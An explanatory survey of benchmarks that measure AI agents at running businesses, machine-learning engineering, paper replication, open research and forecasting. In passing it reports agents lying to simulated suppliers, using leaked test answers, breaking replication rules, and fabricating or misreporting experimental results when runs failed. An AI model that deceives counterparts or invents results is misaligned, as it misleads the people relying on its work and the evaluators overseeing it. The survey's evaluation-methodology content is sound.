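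Designers could combine the two methods. They know a vending simulator's hidden demand numbers, so they can compute the best selling price for a can the agent has already bought, as in the $2.17 example. They could then score the agent's pricing against that optimum and use the final balance to judge its negotiation.

### How much depends on the simulator

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending operations at several sites, makes a related complaint that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why agents succeed or fail. It lists several simulators that address this problem. E-Commerce Bench, which has up to four online stores sharing a warehouse, profiles agents on different parts of the job. Business Arena, which simulates a cross-border shop, traces gains and losses to particular actions. These features seem useful because a developer who knows only that an agent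 earned $9,000 can't tell what to fix.

A harder problem is that the designer invents the economy. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with different daily fees in their simulator. When they raised the fee from $2 to $5, every run ended before day 100. When they removed it, sales did not rise, because the agent tended to wait for the next day instead of working. They tried these changes on only one weak model, so it is unclear whether such changes would alter the ranking of the top models. A large gap between two agents is meaningful because all agents face the same rules, but the dollar amounts are specific to the simulator.

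A similar doubt applies to the suppliers. In the first version, GPT-4o wrote their replies, using facts about real wholesalers. An agent that is good at persuading GPT-4o may not persuade a real wholesaler, who could phone a competitor to check a quoted price. This matters because the best agents all get low purchase prices, and Andon Labs found that several did so partly by lying.

Agents may also know how the simulator works. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the structure of the sales equation from the published paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and came 12th. Knowing the form of the equation evidently didn't earn it a high rank, perhaps because the numbers in it are still hidden.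 Its suspicion may have made it too cautious, in which case the score understates what it would earn if it believed the business was real, but one model's run isn't enough to establish this.

The test simulates customers, the least predictable part of a real business, more simply than anything else. In the first version, buyers never told friends that the machine had kept their money. Andon Labs added refund demands and unreliable suppliers to the second version, drawing on its experience with real vending machines. It has also started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. In December 2026, all 15 businesses on the benchmark's page had lost money, and none had made more than four sales. Finding customers for a new website is a different task from stocking a vending machine when the simulation supplies the customers.

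## The case for machine-learning tasks with a measured result

A machine-learning task can use real materials, whereas a vending simulator needs invented customers. The agent works with the same kinds of code, data and graphics processors that engineers use. Its work produces numbers that a program can read, so the designer needs no judge. These numbers include the time a training script takes to run, a trained model's accuracy on data it hasn't seen, and its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers.

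Designers can also give experts the same task, machine and number of hours as the model. The largest such comparison in machine learning has 61 experts, while the human comparison in the first vending simulator had only one player.

AI companies have another reason to want such tests. Their safety policies identify automating AI research as a capability to watch for, because a system that can do it could speed up the development of its successors.

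### From short scripts to Kaggle medals

*MLAgentBench* (2023) was an early test of this kind, with 13 tasks. *FML-bench* (2025) says that most of them are single-file scripts, unlike real engineering work, and that each needs its own evaluator, which makes it hard to add tasks.

For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They started with 5,673 finished competitions, removed the less carefully vetted "community" ones, reviewed the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. They estimated that, not counting the time to train the model, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the tasks, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15.

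The agent gets the competition's description and data, a computer with one graphics processor, and 24 hours. It has to train a model and submit a file of that model's predictions. When Kaggle kept the original test answers secret, as it often does, the designers usually held back 10% of the public training data as a new test set. The agent can use a program to check whether its file is valid, but not how well it scores.

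Each competition has its own metric, so an average of the raw scores would be meaningless. Chan and colleagues therefore compare each submission with the competition's final human leaderboard and apply Kaggle's medal rules. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% get at least a bronze medal and the top 5% at least a silver. The top ten get gold, plus one more team for every 500 that entered. The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

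The improvement needed for a medal therefore varies widely between competitions, as the thresholds listed in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) show. In a competition to clean up scanned documents, doing nothing gives an error of 0.265 and gold required 0.018 or less, a 93% reduction. In a competition to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, doing nothing gives a loss of 1.096 and gold required 0.984. That is a reduction of only 10%, but just 13 of 1,688 teams achieved it. Nobody can predict other people's preferences perfectly and reach a loss of 0, so a standard based on what people achieved is sensible here.

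The best agent in 2024, since surpassed, combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle tasks, and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but only 0.8% with the scaffold from MLAgentBench. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out, while the MLAgentBench scaffold tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

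In April 2026, the top entry on the official leaderboard, on OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* page, scored 77.8%, but its developers had declared that their agent used leaked test answers. The best entry without such a declaration scored 61.3%. Newer papers report scores above that. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei, reports 70.2% over three runs of 24 hours per task. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reported 80.0%, or 60 of the 75 tasks, in August. The latest, *Pro² Agent* (2026), reported 76.0% in November from a single run with 48 hours per task.

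Each agent's developers produced these figures, under different limits, so the order of the three is uncertain. The rise since 2024 is far too large for that to explain, and it doesn't depend entirely on specialised scaffolds. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, and it won medals in 73.3% of the tasks. Its model fees were $38,370, against $3,054 for their own system.

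### Reading a medal rate

Medals have sharp thresholds, so a tiny change in accuracy can gain or lose one, while a large improvement that stays below the threshold counts for nothing. In *MLE-World* (2026), this reversed the ranking of two agents. The basic version of AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its submissions, and an agent called Fusion won gold in 5.9%. But Fusion produced a valid file 96.1% of the time, against 78.4% for AIDE, and its average position on the human leaderboards was 10.4 percentile points higher. A single task produced 17 of the experiment's 31 gold medals. For this reason, the paper bases its conclusions on the average percentile, which is also useful for comparing agents with similar medal rates.

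The medals are also easier to win than they were for the original contestants. Agents can use techniques that didn't exist when the competition ran. Developers can test one version of an agent and use its grades to revise the next, as *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports having done. That paper warns that a medal assigned by the benchmark isn't the same as one won in a live competition. An 80% medal rate is good evidence that agents can do routine predictive modelling well, but weak evidence of how they would place against today's contestants.

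*FML-bench* criticizes MLE-bench for a different reason, which is that it emphasizes data management and submission formatting, and this may take attention away from understanding machine learning. The criticism seems partly right. In 2024 many agents failed to submit a valid file, so the score measured basic competence as much as modelling skill. But Pro² Agent submitted a valid file for every task, so formatting does not explain its failures.

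### Experts with the same hours and machines

A Kaggle leaderboard records how well people did, but not how long they worked or what hardware they had. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) controls both. It has seven environments, each an open-ended research-engineering problem. According to the survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), the aim is to lower either a loss or a run time. Experts and agents work in the same environment with the same setup.

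RE-Bench normalises scores in the same way as the canteen example. An agent or expert who beats the reference solution scores more than 1.

The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per environment. They scored above zero in 82% of attempts, so the problems are feasible in a working day. They matched or beat the reference in 24%, so it is a demanding but reachable standard. In about 13 attempts, an expert scored nothing after eight hours of work, so testing only one or two people per problem could easily have produced a very misleading human baseline.

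Wijk and colleagues compared people and agents using "best of *k*", which counts only the highest-scoring of *k* attempts. A total of 32 hours could be divided into four eight-hour attempts by different people, or many more short runs by an agent.

| Total time per environment | Comparison of scores |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
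| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents used models that were public in 2024, so the table can't be used to judge what agents can do now. It is still a good reason to distrust any claim that agents beat experts, or lose to them, if the claim gives only one time limit, because a two-hour test and a 32-hour test of the same agents would have supported opposite conclusions. This is probably because people need time to read unfamiliar code and then keep improving, while the 2024 agents quickly reached a decent solution and gained less from additional time.

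The 32-hour figure combines separate attempts, though, and nobody in the study worked on one problem for that long. An expert on the fourth day of a single project would have had three days of earlier work to build on, so the human advantage in a real 32-hour project may have been larger than the table shows.

Reporting the best of several attempts also raises a score without any attempt getting better, as with the repeated canteen runs. The gain is smaller than the canteen calculation implies when almost no one can solve some of the problems. In MLE-bench, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance in every competition, eight attempts at each would have won a medal in 77% of competitions. The actual figure was 34.1%. Extra attempts mostly helped in competitions where o1-preview already had a realistic chance of a medal.

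### Linear or logarithmic

A normalised score depends on a choice that rarely gets much attention. Suppose that a script takes 10 seconds at the start, the reference solution takes 2 seconds, and an agent gets it down to 4. On a linear scale, the agent's score is

(10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75

On a logarithmic scale, it is

log(10 / 4) / log(10 / 2) = 0.57

The linear scale measures seconds saved, and the agent saved six, compared with eight for the reference solution. On the logarithmic scale, which measures proportional improvement, each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score.

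| Run time | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 4 seconds (agent) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 2 seconds (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 second | 1.13 | 1.43 |

The right scale depends on what the speed is for. Someone who runs the script once a day saves five seconds when its runtime falls from 10 seconds to 5, but only one second when it falls from 2 to 1. A laboratory that keeps its processors busy all day can run twice as many experiments after either improvement, so the logarithmic scale suits it better.

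The choice of scale also affects claims like "four times as high". If one competitor gets the script down to 9 seconds and another to 6, the second scores 4 times as high on the linear scale and 4.8 times as high on the logarithmic one. The ratios in RE-Bench compare normalised scores, so a ratio of four doesn't mean that one side's code ran four times as fast.

### Research competitions and published records

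Improving a script or a Kaggle model rarely requires a new idea. To test agents on problems that do require one, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) took seven tasks from competitions held at machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2024. The tasks include predicting rainfall from satellite data and making an image model forget some of its training data. *MLRC-Bench* uses the linear scale, with the organisers' baseline at 0 and the top human entry at 100. The agent can edit only the files that contain its method, and it never sees the test data while it works.

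The best agent used an experimental Gemini model from late 2024 and averaged 9.3 over seven tasks, mostly because it scored 43.1 on rainfall prediction. Its average over the other six was 3.7. One task could also ruin an average, because a linear score has no lower limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the highest score of the five models on several tasks, but its method for the forgetting task was so harmful that it scored −94.7 there and −5.2 overall. Without that task, Claude would have averaged 9.7 and Gemini 9.9.

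Seven tasks are too few to rank agents reliably, and the models are old. Two other findings probably matter more. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from top competitors and published papers, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5, so a lack of good ideas was evidently not its only problem. They also had language models rate the novelty of the agents' ideas, and the ratings correlated poorly with how well the methods worked, which is a strong argument for measuring results.

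*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' results with the best in the research literature. Its 20 tasks come from 17 papers and include predicting the properties of molecules, forecasting time series and solving mathematical word problems. The agent gets no starting code and isn't told the best result or how anyone achieved it. It has 24 hours on one H200, a powerful graphics processor, to train a model and submit predictions.

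As of February 2026, agents had beaten the human record in four of the 20 tasks. That count uses the best result on each task from 14 agents, each run at least ten times per task, for a total of at least 140 attempts per task. Only 1.58% of the results exceeded the record, and little more than half of the submissions were valid. But the agents used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old, and the pretrained models provided for them to build on dated from 2021 or earlier. Stronger agents might well beat more records, so four is better treated as a minimum.

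AIRS-Bench uses a logarithmic scale, so raising accuracy from 90% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, since both remove nine-tenths of the errors. The human record scores 1, and the best agent averaged 0.40. The worst valid result from any agent in the experiment scores 0, so every score depends on which other agents took part. If a new agent in the example above submits a script that takes 100 seconds, the zero moves from 10 seconds to 100, and the original agent's score rises from 0.57 to 0.82 although its script still takes 4 seconds. RE-Bench avoids this by setting the zero at a fixed starting solution.

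### Training a language model as the task

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is probably the closest public test to an AI company's own work. It tests how well an AI agent can do post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. A base model has learnt to continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The agent gets one of four small base models, internet access and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. It must raise the model's score on one of seven existing benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. It has to find its own training data and write all the code.

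One run by Claude Opus 4.5 shows how the agent has to allocate a limited time budget. The base model solved none of the first coding problems it tried. Claude found about 203,000 training examples and made the mistake of starting to train on all of them. The job hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete, so Claude had used most of its budget and had no trained model. With just under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and got the model to 28.7%. It used the remaining time for another round with 30,000 examples and finished at 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

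The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training raised scores less. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models. The developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%, although the developers had used far more computing power. Agents beat some of those versions on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got one small Gemma model to 89% on function calling (writing correct commands for other software), while Google's own version scored 67%. Unlike Google, which had to make its model good at many things, the agent had to raise only one score.

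Function calling has a weight of only about 7%, but it accounts for roughly a third of Claude Opus 4.6's gain over the base models. Its results also varied enormously between runs. Version 1.2 of the benchmark, which *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes, leaves it out. Applying the new weights to the March results puts GPT-5.4 first with 19.4% and moves Claude Opus 4.6 down to 18.9%.

The same calculation gives 19.4% for the base models with no further training when their prompts contain a few solved examples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the tests gave the agents' models no examples. Even so, much of what the agents achieved in ten hours may have come from teaching the models the expected answer format, which a better prompt can also do.

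Pro² Agent has since scored 30.7% with the original weights. It had 24 hours on an older processor, so its score isn't directly comparable with the March ones. Scores here also depend on the scaffold. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. A model judge checks each run for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

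### Tests inside the laboratories

AI companies run similar tests before they release a model and report them in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists six tasks in Anthropic's main suite for AI research. The agent has to speed up kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor), forecast a time series, train a language model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), speed up language-model training, teach a simulated four-legged robot to move, and write a compiler for a new programming language. Anthropic used the same six tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

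*Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results for five of the tasks. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make the model generally available.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Time series, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Language-model training, average speed-up | 17× | 34× | 52× |
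| Four-legged robot, highest score | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| New compiler, tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

On the training task, Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up cut the script's run time to 1.9% of the original, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5. On a linear scale, the two models would look nearly equal, because Mythos Preview removed 98% of the run time and Opus 4.5 removed 94%. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6 is one doubling above Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview is another 0.6 of a doubling above Opus 4.6.

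The other rows are less regular. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor on three of the five tasks. Two rows also report the best result from several runs, which tends to rise with the number of runs, so the average speed-up in the training row is better for comparison. A script that trains a model 52 times as fast speeds up research by less than that, because researchers do much else besides wait for the script.

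Anthropic considers this suite saturated, according to *Section 2*, because Mythos Preview beat the top human performance on every task. "Saturated" here means that the tests are no longer useful for a safety decision, not that scores are crowded near a ceiling, as it usually does. The table still separates the three models clearly. While a model scored below a good engineer, the company could argue that it couldn't replace one. A model that scores above the engineer may or may not be able to replace one, and a higher speed-up doesn't show whether it can.

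Once tests are saturated, decisions about a model have to rest on other evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found that most of the company's autonomy tests were already saturated for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again concluded that the model couldn't replace its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Staff who use a model every day may know things about it that timed tasks can't measure, but they are judging their own employer's product, and with only 16 respondents, one changed answer moves the result by about six percentage points.

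## The case for replicating papers and judging open research

Anthropic turned to its staff's judgement when most of its measured tests were saturated. Some benchmark designers rely on judgement from the start, arguing that asking for improvement on a single number rewards tuning (trying many small changes and keeping those that help). A researcher also has to choose a question, design an experiment that could answer it, and report the result truthfully.

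Suppose an agent has to find out how school canteens can waste less food. It can lower its forecast error by trying 500 settings. But somebody has to read the work, because the error doesn't show whether the agent should have forecast leftovers instead of meals, whether three schools were enough, or whether the agent reported that the method failed at one of them.

### How PaperBench grades a replication

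*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference highlighted in 2024. The agent gets each paper with some clarifications from its authors and has to write all the code itself, including a script that produces the paper's results. This is harder than CORE-Bench, where the agent works from the authors' code. PaperBench agents can search the web but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Ten of 646 runs broke this rule and scored 0.

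When the agent finishes, the benchmark copies the agent's files to a clean machine and runs the script there. This helps the grader distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

The grader uses a rubric that the agent never sees. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks writing each paper's rubric with one of its authors. They started with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the core contributions, and kept splitting it until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. These final items are called leaves because the rubric branches like a tree, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 in total. The grader passes or fails each leaf on one of three criteria: whether the code for a step looks correct, whether the step ran, or whether the output agrees with the paper. Every item is weighted by importance, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the items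 under it.

A very small rubric for an invented paper on canteen demand might look like this:

| Branch | Leaf | Weight in branch | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting method (weight 2) | The code is correct | 1 | Pass |
| | The method ran on all three schools | 1 | Pass |
| | Its error is lower than the old method's | 2 | Fail |
| Ordering experiment (weight 1) | The code is correct | 1 | Pass |
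| | The simulation ran for ten weeks | 1 | Fail |
| | Waste falls as much as in the paper | 3 | Fail |

The scores are

forecasting = (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

ordering = (1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.2

total = (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.4

This agent scores 40% without reproducing either finding. Starace and colleagues give partial credit so that scores rise gradually as agents improve, but this means a score of 40% doesn't show that an agent reproduced 40% of the findings. They also offer a cheaper version that grades only the code, without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same type of scaffold, so code that looks right is weak evidence that it will reproduce the results.

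### How accurate the model judge is

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues had a model, o3-mini, grade each leaf separately. To test this judge, they graded attempts at five papers by hand. The judge agreed with the human grades on 83% of leaves, while random guessing would agree on 48%. Its F1 score was also 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that the humans confirmed with the share of the humans' passes that the judge found. Using o1 as the judge raised F1 only to 0.84 and the cost per attempt from $66 to $830.

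An error rate of 17% can distort scores even if the judge favours nobody. Suppose that all leaves have equal weight, and that the judge is wrong about 17% of the leaves that deserve a pass and 17% of those that deserve a fail. An attempt that deserves 20% would get

0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.30

and one that deserves 80% would get 0.70. The errors don't cancel out. They pull both scores towards the middle and shrink a 60-point gap to 40 points. The real judge is probably stricter with bad work than this, because it gave GPT-4o's attempts an average of only 4.1%. But five papers are a small test, and none of the attempts was an effort to fool the judge. Starace and colleagues say that someone should test judges with such attempts.

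### Replication scores in 2025 and 2026

The best agent in the main 2025 experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. Most of the other models often stopped early, so Starace and colleagues tried a scaffold that made agents use all their time. The scaffold raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%.

They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, much like the agents in RE-Bench. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it takes their best attempt but averages o1's. The participants could also use ChatGPT.

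These scores are now out of date. A more recent test, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), comes from a different group, UniPat AI, and most of its 93 tasks are outside machine learning. An agent might have to simulate an antenna or a chemical reaction in specialist software. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 58.2%. A reproduction counts as complete only if it scores above 90%, which Astra achieved on 13 tasks and Fable on 12. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents tested produced a complete reproduction.

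The scores of 21% and 59% aren't directly comparable, because each *PAPERBENCHX* task covers one key experiment, while each PaperBench task covers a whole paper, and the two benchmarks use different judges. In *PAPERBENCHX*, GPT-5.6 Sol grades the items that need interpretation, although it was also one of the ten systems tested. Still, an agent that gets more than half the credit in unfamiliar scientific software would very probably beat the 2025 scores on PaperBench. Less powerful models can still score low on machine-learning papers. In *SA-Bench* (2026), which grades how closely a replication follows the meaning of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.23 and 0.36, depending on the scaffold and setting.

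### Published problems with the solution removed

Replication tests whether an agent can carry out somebody else's idea, while ResearchGym, by Garikaparthi and colleagues, also tests whether it can come up with its own. They took five papers that conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent has to invent a method that beats the strongest of these baselines. The original scripts compute the score, so the test needs no judge. To stop the agent from looking up the answer, they limited its web search to material from before late 2024 and blocked 160 addresses.

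GPT-5 had three runs at each task, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Sub-tasks usually apply the same method to other data or settings.

Even the one success was mixed. The task, explaining a model's predictions about time series, had two main measures. GPT-5 scored 0.589 on the first, better than the baseline (0.448) and the published method (0.463), but 0.525 on the second, worse than both (0.573 and 0.602). The result counts as a success because the gain on the first measure was larger than the loss on the second.

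Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to improve the results by giving the agents another 12 hours and $10, but this didn't help. In other runs, they told GPT-5 the core idea of the published method, and it still failed to beat the baselines. On one task, the part of its program that should have generated training data never produced any, and its final score was 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method. This agrees with the experiment in which GPT-4o did worse after getting ideas from top competitors. But the agents' ideas were also a limitation, since in more than 20 runs at one task, every method they proposed followed the same recipe under a different name.

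GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested two somewhat newer agents, with more time and money:

| Agent | Limits per run | Average normalised score | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, average of three runs | 12 hours, $10 | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 24 hours, $20 | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 24 hours, $20 | 0.62 | 62.6% |

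The published method scores 1 on this scale, and the baselines score between about 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the task. Neither newer agent clearly beat a baseline on any task. More recent systems probably would, and the best ones would probably win more than one time in 15. *JANUS* (2026) reports that its research agent beat every human baseline on 43.3% of the tasks in MLS-Bench-Lite, which also asks for better machine-learning methods. The developers tested their own system on different tasks, so this doesn't show how it would do on ResearchGym.

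### Questions with no published answer

ResearchGym still tells the agent what to improve. Some developers have tested more open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough to be accepted at a workshop. But acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

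Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data in a table has changed in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model fees, rented GPUs and full web access. The questions did not hint at promising approaches.

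The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agent had done the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, although nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors. The authors also thought its first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The work went wrong when the agent dropped those ideas after they failed their first tests. The tests used small sets of invented or hand-picked data, which couldn't settle the question. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, an inference that Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called "a huge leap". The agent didn't change direction in the 110 hours left before the original deadline.

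A model reviewed the agent's drafts over fifteen rounds, raised many of the faults that the authors later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model fees unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold. This agent found more realistic data but used up its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to make a new contribution. This result makes it less likely that the original scaffold caused the failures, although that scaffold had crashed repeatedly.

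Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. An agent that could answer a third of such questions would fail both about 44% of the time, since (2/3)² ≈ 0.44. The graders were co-authors of the study, had their own preferred answers, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. They published the reviews so that others can check them, but could release the full logs for only one of the papers.

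The study also has no human baseline. The original authors had months, and nobody gave another researcher the same six days. Many people might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection in that time. But lack of time does not convincingly explain the agent's result, because the agent settled on its approach early and left much of its budget unused.

### Fluent text and invented results

A judge who sees only a finished paper may be too impressed by good writing, and a well-written paper can report experiments that never happened. Garikaparthi and colleagues avoided model judges partly because agents can persuade such judges with ideas that only look new.

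In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research topics from machine-learning workshops and had a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments on ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In the case they traced through the logs, the experiment failed to run and the agent generated simulated results instead. Agents did this even when instructed not to make up results.

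The papers scored low for soundness, averaging 3.73 from the model judge and 4.42 from human reviewers on a scale of 1 to 10. The humans mainly read the papers, and one noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The judge could also read the code and logs, and it found more invented results than the humans did. This is a good reason to show judges the working files, but the count of eight comes from the judge itself.

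Newer agents may make up fewer results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in Opus 4.8's runs where a helper agent misreported a result. The main agent, which was instructed to check the helpers' work, caught all five before the final draft.

Chen and colleagues also compared their judge with ten experienced human reviewers. The judge's scores differed from a human's by about as much as two humans' scores differed from each other, and the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant. This is only limited support for the judge, because a small sample can miss a real difference and the NeurIPS experiment shows that human reviewers often disagree.

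Scores also depend on the judge. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models reviewed the same five AI-written papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. Two reviews of one paper by the same model differed by only about half a point. Both models rated the papers higher on correctness than on novelty, so their marks on each criterion may be more useful than their overall marks. Human review scores are also a weak guide to later citations. *PaperScorer* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.25 between the two, and a model trained on past acceptance decisions predicted citations about as well.

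Designers can make judges less easily swayed by good writing. *PAPERBENCHX* reruns every submission and counts only the results from the rerun. The agent's report can help the judge find evidence but can't replace that evidence. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) assesses both the presentation of AI-written papers and the claims that the AI made up, which should make it harder for clear writing to hide false content.

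Rerunning a paper's code catches invented numbers but not a badly chosen experiment. Opus 4.8 supplied code that reproduced every result in the two papers that the authors rejected, and only someone who understood the research question could see that the results didn't answer it.

That kind of judgement is expensive. An MLR-Bench paper cost at most $2.40 in model fees. One pass through PaperBench with o1 cost about $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for the judge. A shadow evaluation needs up to $3,000 in model fees per question, plus days of an expert's time, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. Each question also stops being a fair test once its paper is public, because an agent can look up the answer. One of the two papers is already public.

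## The case for questions about events that have not happened

A shadow evaluation works only while the paper stays private, but a question about a future event needs no secrecy because its answer doesn't exist yet. In September, for example, neither a model's training data nor a search engine can contain the number of meals that a school canteen will sell in November.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about events that have not yet happened, which avoids three problems with earlier tests. Those tests used events that happened after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. Karger and colleagues object that each new model has a later cut-off, so the questions soon become unusable for newer models. The stated cut-off may also be wrong, because later rounds of training can add newer facts, and developers have a financial interest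 in high scores on a fixed set of questions.

New events also provide a steady supply of questions. Metaculus argues that a forecasting test can't saturate, because its writers can always ask about something more obscure, more precise or further in the future. This can make the questions harder, but a question that is hard because its outcome is close to chance won't distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

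### A round of ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describes the current version.

Half of the questions come from platforms where people already forecast, such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. One such "market" question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data, using fixed templates. These "dataset" questions include whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average, and whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular swimming record.

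The timetable for the round of 9 November 2025 follows from the rules that Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out for entrants:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 October (freeze date) | The Institute draws the questions |
| 9 November, 00:00 UTC | It publishes them |
| 9 November, 23:59 UTC | Entrants' forecasts are due |
| 23 November | The Institute starts to check forecasts against outcomes |
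| 29 December | A new system can enter the ranking |

The ten days before publication leave time to survey human forecasters in the rounds that include them. Developers get only one day, so answering every question by hand is impractical.

A market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question can take up to eight, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The last outcomes for the November 2025 round are therefore due in November 2035. Until a market question resolves, the scorer compares each forecast with the previous day's market price. It replaces this provisional score when the outcome is known.

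The benchmark fills in missing forecasts so that entrants can't gain an unfair advantage by skipping hard questions. In the original design, a missing dataset forecast counts as 50%, and a missing market forecast counts as the market price on the due date. Karger and colleagues admit that some people may find the second rule too generous. They chose it so that entrants wouldn't gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the market websites.

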